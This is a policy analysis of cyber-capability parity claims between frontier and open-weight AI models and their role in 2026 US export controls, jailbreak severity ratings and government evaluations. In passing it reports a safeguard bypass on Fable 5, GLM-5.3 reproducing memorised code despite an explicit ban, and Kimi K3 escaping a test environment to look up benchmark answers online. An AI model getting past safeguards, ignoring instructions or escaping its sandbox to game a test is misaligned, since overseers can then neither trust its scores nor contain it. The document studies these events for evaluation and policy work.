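|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
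| Science questions (GPQA) | 72.6% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 25.4% | 44.6% | 63.0% |
| Exploiting known web flaws (CVE-Bench) | 26.7% | 36.0% | 65.6% |
| Capture-the-flag tasks (Cybench) | 16.7% | 35.5% | 73.5% |

CAISI's comparison did not include o1, and GPT-5 came out about seven months after R1, so the results cannot settle whether DeepSeek's original claim was right. But they show that whether two models look equal depends heavily on the ability tested. The first R1 was 2 points behind GPT-5 on general knowledge and 57 points behind on capture-the-flag tasks. The near-tie on general knowledge is weak evidence of parity, because all seven models scored between 85% and 91%.

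Officials have also cited gaps between models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that it showed American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But by then, R1's score on the capture-the-flag tasks had doubled from one version to the next in about four months.

### The June 2026 export controls

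On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days before release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, said these reviews would cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). If so, a company could avoid a review by showing that its model was only as good as an existing one.

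A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The model has the same hacking ability as Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic relied on safeguards to block its full use. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, bypassed some of those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass on 11 June and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, including those of other companies.

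The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That evening Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

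Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, as reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The legal basis was new because the Commerce Department had consistently held that using software remotely does not count as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

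Anthropic's public defence relied on a claim of parity. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the flaws found through the bypass as minor and already known, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit for one flaw. Anthropic tried eight other models on that task, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

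This is good evidence that an attacker gained very little from the outputs in Amazon's report. It is not evidence that the nine models are equally good at hacking, because models that can all do this task might still differ on harder ones.

Anthropic's argument was about the marginal risk of the bypass. It did not claim that the models were equal, and the same announcement describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

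That argument leaves open whether the same bypass could have produced something that Haiku 4.5 cannot. Amazon's examples are only a lower bound on what the bypass could release. To find out more, testers would have to use it on tasks that only Mythos-level models can do, and compare the results with those of weaker models. Anthropic's announcement says the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but describes no such test.

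The government thought the bypass gave access to much more. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the stronger model's full hacking abilities. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. If both statements were true, it would not matter that weaker models could reproduce a few easy examples.

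There is also a case for acting before anyone has confirmed such a fear. If leaving a dangerous product on the market is nine times as bad as needlessly withdrawing a safe one, acting is justified when there is more than a 10% chance that the bypass gives access to the model's full abilities. A withdrawal is also easy to reverse. But this one was disruptive, since hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, according to Anthropic. A few days of testing might have settled whether the bypass gave access to the model's full abilities.

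Some of the government's complaints had nothing to do with test results. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless in its response to the warning. A source close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix anything. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. By that account, officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. All this makes it hard to say how much any comparison of models contributed to the order.

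Many security professionals sided with Anthropic, and some went further than the company had. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos organised, called Mythos-class models good at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Stamos was more careful in an interview for Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said other models could do what had alarmed the White House, but only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. His claim fits the spring's exploit-building tests much better than the letter's does.

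In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether his department had tested every model against the same standard. They also requested the results. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Unless the government publishes that evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether it compared Fable 5 with other models.

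On 26 June the government let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew all the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, even though the order had treated the old ones as inadequate.

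*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls listed commitments from Anthropic, such as looking for security risks and telling the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that, in a public post, he attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. As reported, neither explanation mentions weaker models. Anthropic's comparison may have helped, since officials spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the company, but the new classifier and the commitments could explain the decision without it.

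### GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6 and the "Mythos-like" label

On 22 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. The model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, where Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. In *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, Axios compared the two scores and asked why only Anthropic faced export controls. Neither the White House nor OpenAI responded to its questions.

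If each model attempted all 1,507 CyberGym tasks once, the 90% confidence interval for the gap between their scores is about −0.4 to +4.0 percentage points, which would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. The scores are therefore fairly good evidence that the two models are equally able to reproduce known flaws from a description, if the companies used similar harnesses and budgets.

The CyberGym scores are poor evidence of anything more, because the benchmark was nearly saturated and does not test exploit-building. Mythos Preview had been far ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploit-building in the spring. OpenAI's update may have closed that gap, but a CyberGym score could not show whether it did.

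The question about unequal treatment was still fair, even if the models were not exactly equal. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. If Mythos 5 was too dangerous for vetted foreign partners, the government needed a reason to think GPT-5.5-Cyber was not. OpenAI was expanding its partnerships with organisations in Germany, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere that same week.

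Days later, the government did use the comparison against OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners at first. An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not how the company wanted to release models in the long term.

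In this case a parity claim led to a restriction. Officials had seen what GPT-5.6 could do before they made the request, so they may have had good evidence, but the public had only the claim itself. Later results are broadly consistent with the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Mythos Preview on the public version of ExploitBench, though the set-ups may have differed and it did much worse on newer flaws. Still, a request for a short delay does not require proof that two models are equal.

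### The small models that recognised Mythos's flaws

In April, AISLE found that small, cheap models could recognise one of the software flaws used to showcase Mythos Preview when they were shown the function containing it. By June, some commentators were making a much broader claim. In *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier said that smaller, cheaper open-source models can match the performance of Mythos and Fable "with more sophisticated prompting", sometimes by working together.

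The article cites no test for this remark. AISLE's original experiment would not support it. AISLE's later scanner is closer to what Schneier described, but it found flaws without exploiting them.

Schneier also predicted that other models would match the creativity and tenacity of Mythos within months, and open-source ones slightly later, so he evidently thought none had yet. This prediction has held up better than the claim about small models. The open-weight models that have since come close to Mythos at hacking are large and recent, not the small ones that AISLE tested.

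AISLE's result does not appear in the House members' letter, or in published accounts of Lutnick's letters and Kessler's testimony. The House members did write that leading systems "may possess capabilities that overlap in meaningful respects". They attributed this to public reporting and gave it as a reason to request test results. Such reporting can justify that request, but not much more.

### Kimi K3 and a gap that closed

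People who opposed the June controls also argued that China was catching up. Stamos said Chinese open models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing flaws. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Keven Knight, who runs the security company Talion, said a Chinese company had just launched a platform that "mirrors Mythos". He concluded that the United States needed to stop restricting Anthropic soon. Neither man cited a test result in these remarks.

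Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 a few weeks later, on 16 July, and many regarded it as China's most powerful model. On 23 July, CAISI and AISI reported that it was far behind the leading American models at building exploits. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented the result as a challenge to the growing anxiety in Washington about Chinese open-source AI. CAISI made official use of the comparison by publishing it, but Shen's article does not connect it to any decision about chips, export controls or open-weight models.

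The finding was sound, but open-weight models did not stay far behind for long. On 23 October, three months after the assessment, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found to be about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking three simulated networks. The two assessments used some different tests, so they don't show how much Kimi models improved at each skill. Even so, a policy based on the gap found in July would have needed revising by the end of the year.

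AISI also estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months. If that lag holds, Mythos 5, released on 9 June, should have an open-weight equal between early October and early January. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public in November, within that range. The lag estimate was more useful for planning, because a minister cannot tell from a 44-point gap on ExploitBench how long the gap will last. A government that needs a year to write a rule should assume that today's leading abilities will be downloadable before the rule takes effect.

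### How much the claims influenced decisions

| Claim | Decision at stake | Influence on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 performs like o1 | Limits on chip sales to China | Plausible; it shaped the debate, but decisions went both ways |
| Weaker models can do what Fable 5 did after the bypass | Imposing the June controls | Documented that officials heard the claim and rejected it |
| The same claim, with Anthropic's later tests | Lifting the controls | Plausible |
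| No other model surpasses the bar set by Mythos | Restricting only Anthropic | Documented, by one unnamed official |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber rivals Mythos 5 | Restricting only Anthropic | Not shown |
| GPT-5.6 is "Mythos-like" | Limiting the release of GPT-5.6 | Documented, by one unnamed source |
| Small models match Mythos | Imposing or lifting the June controls | Not shown |
| Kimi K3 is far behind at hacking | None identified | Not shown |

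These cases offer little evidence that parity claims have made the US government too lenient. Companies and commentators who used parity to argue against restrictions mostly failed to persuade officials, at least at first. The comparisons that most clearly influenced policy came from the government's side, and officials used them to justify restricting models.

Officials in these cases can be criticized for acting on comparisons that outsiders could not check. "Surpasses the bar set by Mythos" and "Mythos-like" both depend on a threshold, but the government has published no test, score or margin that defines it. Mayer Brown suggests that once the Commerce Department has identified the technical parameters that concern it, it could publish a control based on them. Every developer would then know the threshold, but developers could tune their models to score just below it, and hackers would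 learn what worries the government most. Officials could still publish the kind of test and the margin while keeping the tasks secret.

### The jailbreak severity framework

The dispute in June was largely about how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, and the industry had no agreed way of measuring that. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has since proposed one. It rates jailbreaks, meaning techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The early draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned bases the rating on four scores:

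- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Capability gain is a parity test in which the assessor compares the jailbroken model's output with what attackers could get elsewhere, for example from public scanners or other companies' models. The highest score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. If the score is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

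Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. One that does the same today has a capability gain of zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw. By the same logic, the outputs in Amazon's report would probably score zero, since Haiku 4.5 and seven other models could produce the one exploit demonstration.

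This is a sensible way to sort reports when a company receives many of them, but it has a serious gap because the assessor scores what somebody happened to get out of the model. A researcher who reports a jailbreak may have tried it only on an easy example, where many other models can match the result. If the assessor then rates it zero and stops, nobody learns what the jailbreak would release on a hard task. The draft lets assessors raise a rating at their discretion but does not require them to try harder tasks first. Anthropic could fix this by requiring assessors to run a jailbreak on tasks that weaker models fail before rating it zero.

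The standard of comparison also changes. When one company releases a model that can find a new class of flaw, a jailbreak that unlocks the same skill in another company's model becomes less severe on the scale, even though attackers in general have become more capable. Anthropic uses a similar comparison to decide what Fable 5 will do for ordinary users. It aims to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix flaws that many of those models can also find. This is reasonable because defenders need to find such flaws before attackers do. But as with the clauses in company frameworks, each company's release can loosen the limits on all the others.

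It also matters who scores the jailbreaks, because a company rating jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in finding that they add little. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that AI companies listen to its reports but dispute how severe the findings are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Anthropic has promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so CAISI could make the comparison itself. The draft does not require anyone to accept the result, and the Commerce Department can still reimpose controls on a model whose jailbreaks are all rated zero.

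## Checking two recent findings: GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, can build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview can. In December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, also open-weight, performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. The table lists a verdict on each finding at each step of making a parity claim.

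| Step | GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Clear, but headlines stretched it | Clear, but "comparably" is vague |
| Versions | Mostly clear; one striking result comes from a lighter version | Clear |
| Tasks | Good for exploits, weak for whole attacks | Good for attacks on small networks; no test of building exploits |
| Elicitation | Good enough for a warning | Good enough for a warning; no further training |
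| Runs | Enough to rule out a large gap | Too few to rule out a large gap |
| Uplift | Not tested | Not tested |
| Independence | Poor alone, better with the government tests | Good |

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai deliberately made GLM-5.3 good at hacking. Axios reported in August that the company had let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, and that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

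Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article on Anthropic's warning, reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%). The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points in Mythos Preview's favour to 2 points in GLM-5.3's, so the two models would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 6 points.

But 6 points is a generous margin when success rates are this low, because a model could succeed little more than half as often as Mythos Preview and still count as its equal. The ratio of success rates is more informative here. GLM-5.3 succeeded 0.89 times as often as Mythos Preview, with a 90% interval from 0.66 to 1.20, which is too wide to fit within the generic-drug rule's limits of 0.80 to 1.25.

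These calculations treat the 410 attempts as independent. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so there were probably ten attempts at each. If so, attempts at the same flaw probably tended to succeed or fail together, and the intervals understate how uncertain the result is for other flaws.

Anthropic's staff know Mythos Preview well but had only a few weeks with the weights of GLM-5.3, so they may have got less out of GLM-5.3 than a patient attacker would. This hardly weakens the finding as a warning, since better elicitation could only make GLM-5.3 look more dangerous.

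Much of the coverage went further than the analysis. Fasano and colleagues wrote that both models have strong capabilities for building end-to-end exploits, but did not quite claim that they are equal. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 writes exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview, which the figures support. The headline of Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026) extends the claim from exploits to hacking in general. "Mythos-class" could also mean Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks.

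GLM-5.3 looks weaker in separate evidence on whole attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular with 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

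Irregular also found a problem that affects many tests of how well models find flaws in code. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes the changes easier to spot. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it does not necessarily favour GLM-5.3 in a comparison. But a model that remembers more code will score higher without being any better at finding flaws in code it has never seen. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the researchers explicitly banned it from doing so. Testers therefore need code that neither model could have seen in training.

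Le Fil IA reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter variant of GLM-5.3, put together a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. That is alarmingly cheap, but it is the price of one attack by one variant, so combining it with the full model's success rate would not give a sound estimate of what an exploit costs on average.

### Who else tested GLM-5.3

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its analysis partly compares the two companies' safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A company that chooses the attacks can easily choose ones its own product resists. The exact percentages matter little here, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, and Le Fil IA reports that unrestricted copies were already circulating.

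Z.ai's own figures are consistent with Anthropic's. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai credited GLM-5.3 with an ability if the model reached it in any of three attempts, and its set-up may differ from CAISI's in other ways. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 83.8%, but that test is too close to saturated to support a claim of parity.

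Although Z.ai and Anthropic are rivals, their agreement is weak confirmation, because neither company gains much from finding that GLM-5.3 is mediocre. Z.ai wants customers to think that the model is good at security work, and Anthropic wants governments to take open-weight models seriously as a danger.

Government testers are therefore more useful as a check. On 17 September CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking, a finding that Anthropic cites. This supports only part of the claim, because the best open-weight model may still fall short of Mythos Preview. Le Fil IA says that CAISI's tests confirm Anthropic's conclusions, but AI agents write its articles and publish them before any human has read them. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that on 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good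 as its predecessor at developing exploits. Z.ai had reported about the same improvement on ExploitBench, so Z.ai's score is probably not badly inflated.

Some people doubted that any of this was very dangerous. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*. On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Lambert noted that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of any such link is some evidence about risk, and it will become stronger if another year passes without one. But it is very weak evidence about what the model can do, because attackers rarely announce which model they used, and six weeks is a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have someone trace it.

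The strongest claim this evidence supports is that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, and probably at least two-thirds as often.

This evidence is enough to warn defenders and for software companies to hurry their fixes to users, but it does not justify relaxing any precautions. Anthropic, for example, could not use it to justify releasing Mythos Preview to the public, because on these figures Mythos Preview might still be one and a half times as good at building exploits, and the gap on whole attacks could be larger.

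The easiest improvement would be for Anthropic to give the transcripts and the result of every attempt to CAISI, or to the academics who built ExploitBench and have already checked its Claude scores. Either group could then confirm the successes, see whether the two models exploited the same flaws, and calculate a proper paired confidence interval, all without new runs.

### What "months behind" measures

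In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index, at the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. This seems to contradict Anthropic, because Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only four months after Mythos Preview came out.

AISI measures how many months an open model is behind by finding a closed model that scores about the same and counting the months between their releases. The result depends on the tasks, which is why GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on ranges.

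The size of the lag also depends on the date at which the count ends. A model that launched in August and equals Mythos Preview, from April, was four months behind at launch and seven months behind by November, although its ability had not changed. Counted up to the present, the lag grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open model.

Sudden jumps make the measure less reliable. Suppose, using invented scores, that the best closed model scores 100 from early February and 150 from 7 April. An open model that arrives in mid-August with a score of 149 almost equals the April model, but on a strict count it is six months behind, because the last closed model it has caught up with is the February one. An open model that arrives at the same time with a score of 101 is also six months behind. The same six-month lag can therefore describe a near-equal of Mythos Preview or a model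 that is nowhere close. AISI counts the spring jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it has seen on its ranges, so this is a practical problem for any estimate made in 2026.

Epoch AI's index also combines many hacking tests, while Anthropic's comparison is about building exploits. If Barry's 6 to 7 months are counted back from GLM-5.3's launch, they give a date in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 would then be weaker than Mythos Preview overall but close to it at building exploits, which fits Irregular's results on long attacks. If the months are counted back from November, the date is in April or May, and the index and Anthropic's analysis agree almost exactly.

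The same model can be both "equal to a model of last spring" and "half a year behind". Journalists and officials tend to use the first description to raise an alarm and the second to reassure. Anyone who quotes a lag should say which ability it covers and give the two dates. For a defender, the later date should be the day the weights were released, because the developer loses control of the model then.

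### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on three ranges with stronger defences than its earlier ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

- Doing Life imitates a small company's network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, the weaker ways of logging in are off, and the machines sign their traffic. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 20 on average. Mythos 5 finished in 2 of 10 and reached step 19 on average.
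- Doing Life Advanced starts the model outside the network with no password and only one vulnerable website to attack. The machines have their updates, and user accounts have fewer privileges. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished once in 10 attempts. Mythos 5 never finished but once got as far as step 21, and the two models' average progress was comparable.
- Zero Energy has no planted route. Security reviewers checked it and knew of no way in. Each model made 12 attempts and neither completed an attack.

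AISI ran both models in the same harness, with the hacking tools included in the Kali Linux operating system and up to 200 million tokens per attempt. It also cut them off from the internet, which was sensible because, according to Constantin, Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in the summer to look up a benchmark's answers online.

AISI turned off the safeguards around Mythos 5 and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through an online service. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests, so refusals did not lower either model's score. This is a fair comparison for a claim about ability. Comparing the two products would give a very different result, because the public cannot get Mythos 5 without safeguards.

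The small number of runs is the weakest part of the finding. One model succeeded in three of ten attempts and the other in two, the same result that led commentators in the spring to declare GPT-5.5 the equal of Mythos Preview. (Faisal refers in one heading to three of ten *networks*, but these were ten attempts on a single network.) The 90% interval for the difference is as wide as it was then, from −21 to +39 points. AISI acknowledges that it cannot rule out modest differences, but the interval also includes fairly large ones.

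Combining the two Doing Life ranges helps a little, giving Kimi K3.1 Pro 4 successes in 20 attempts and Mythos 5 2 in 20. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −9 to +29 percentage points, where positive values favour Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore unlikely to be much worse than Mythos 5 on these networks, but it could be a good deal better. This is the kind of evidence a warning needs, because the warning would still hold if Kimi K3.1 Pro were better. The two models' average progress is consistent with this result. If the number of steps completed has a standard deviation of about 6, a quarter of the full range, the true difference could be anything from 3 steps in Mythos 5's favour to 5 in Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

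Both models scored zero on the Zero Energy range, which is almost no evidence that they are equal, because a model that fails 12 times could still have a success rate of up to 22%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved the range in every run they completed, so it is solvable, and an open-weight model that matches Mythos 5 is still well behind the best closed models. By December, Mythos 5 was no longer even Anthropic's strongest model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has only reached the frontier as it stood in June.

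It got there in about four and a half months, or nearly five counting to the release of the weights. AISI concludes that the lag is still broadly the four to seven months it estimated in July, and expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. At the same pace, a closed model released in December 2026 would have an open-weight equal between April and July 2027.

Each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, a completed attack costs about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced. Neither sum would deter a criminal, though the second estimate comes from a single success.

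Like the older ranges, the new ones have no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. They also include no cloud services. AISI did not test exploit development either, and that omission matters more than usual for this model because its developer had tried to make it worse at exploits.

### The hacking data that Moonshot AI removed

Moonshot AI removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training text and from the environments in which it practised tasks, while keeping its general coding skills. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company did not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also trained a version without the cuts, which solved 90.5% of the tasks on an in-house test of exploiting real flaws, compared with 81% for the released version. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and by Moonshot AI's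 count a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%.

All four scores are multiples of 1/21 (19, 17, 7 and 18 out of 21), so the test may have had only 21 tasks. In that case, the model solved two fewer tasks with the cuts, and the 95% interval for their effect runs from a loss of 32 percentage points to a gain of 13. Moonshot AI's point that K3.1 Pro stays below an existing open model would depend on a single task. The rise from the predecessor's 7 tasks to K3.1 Pro's 17 is much harder to explain by luck. Even with the cuts, K3.1 Pro is far better at exploits than its predecessor, probably because writing exploits depends heavily on the coding skills that Moonshot AI kept.

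Moonshot AI deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since few developers train a second version of a model to test whether a safety measure worked. It also had reason to want the measure to look effective, because a week before the launch, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware.

AISI tested K3.1 Pro as released, with the cuts in place. Someone who downloads the weights can train the model further on hacking data and might recover some of the ability the cuts removed. The uncut version scored about 10 points higher on the in-house test, which gives a rough idea of how much could be recovered. An attacker might gain more than that by training for one narrow purpose, such as exploiting a particular browser. However, training a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters is expensive, and OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss in this way barely raised its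 hacking scores. That result may not carry over to K3.1 Pro, because OpenAI had not removed hacking data from gpt-oss's training.

The released model is the right one to test when the purpose is to warn, because if it already matches Mythos 5, further training can only increase the danger. To claim that K3.1 Pro is *no more capable than* Mythos 5, testers would have to train it further and test the result. AISI did not make that claim.

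At most, this finding shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released, got about as far as Claude Mythos 5 on two simulated company networks with basic defences, no active defenders and a planted route in.

Based on this finding, governments can reasonably tell companies that anyone can now download a model able to attack small networks as well as June's best closed models can. The finding also supports the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic defences, since most attempts on the Doing Life ranges failed even though nobody was monitoring the networks. Governments could use the lag between closed and open models to plan when rules must be ready. But a developer could not cite the finding to justify releasing another model with weak safeguards, because that would require evidence that the new model is no more capable than K3.1 Pro. The finding also does not show that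 removing hacking data makes open weights safe.

More runs on the same ranges would be affordable but would not help much. About 80 runs per model would support a margin of 20 points, which is too wide when success rates are between 10% and 30%. Running K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench would be a better use of the money, because a model can complete a range and still be weak at exploits, as the July tests of Kimi K3 showed. CAISI already has results for the leading closed models, so little would need testing beyond K3.1 Pro. Three attempts at each flaw would cost about $25,000 at Mythos Preview's prices and probably much less with K3.1 Pro. If K3.1 Pro achieved arbitrary code execution on about 20 of the 41 flaws, as the best models did in July, the case for parity would extend to exploits. If it failed on all of them, the claim would have to be limited to the ranges.
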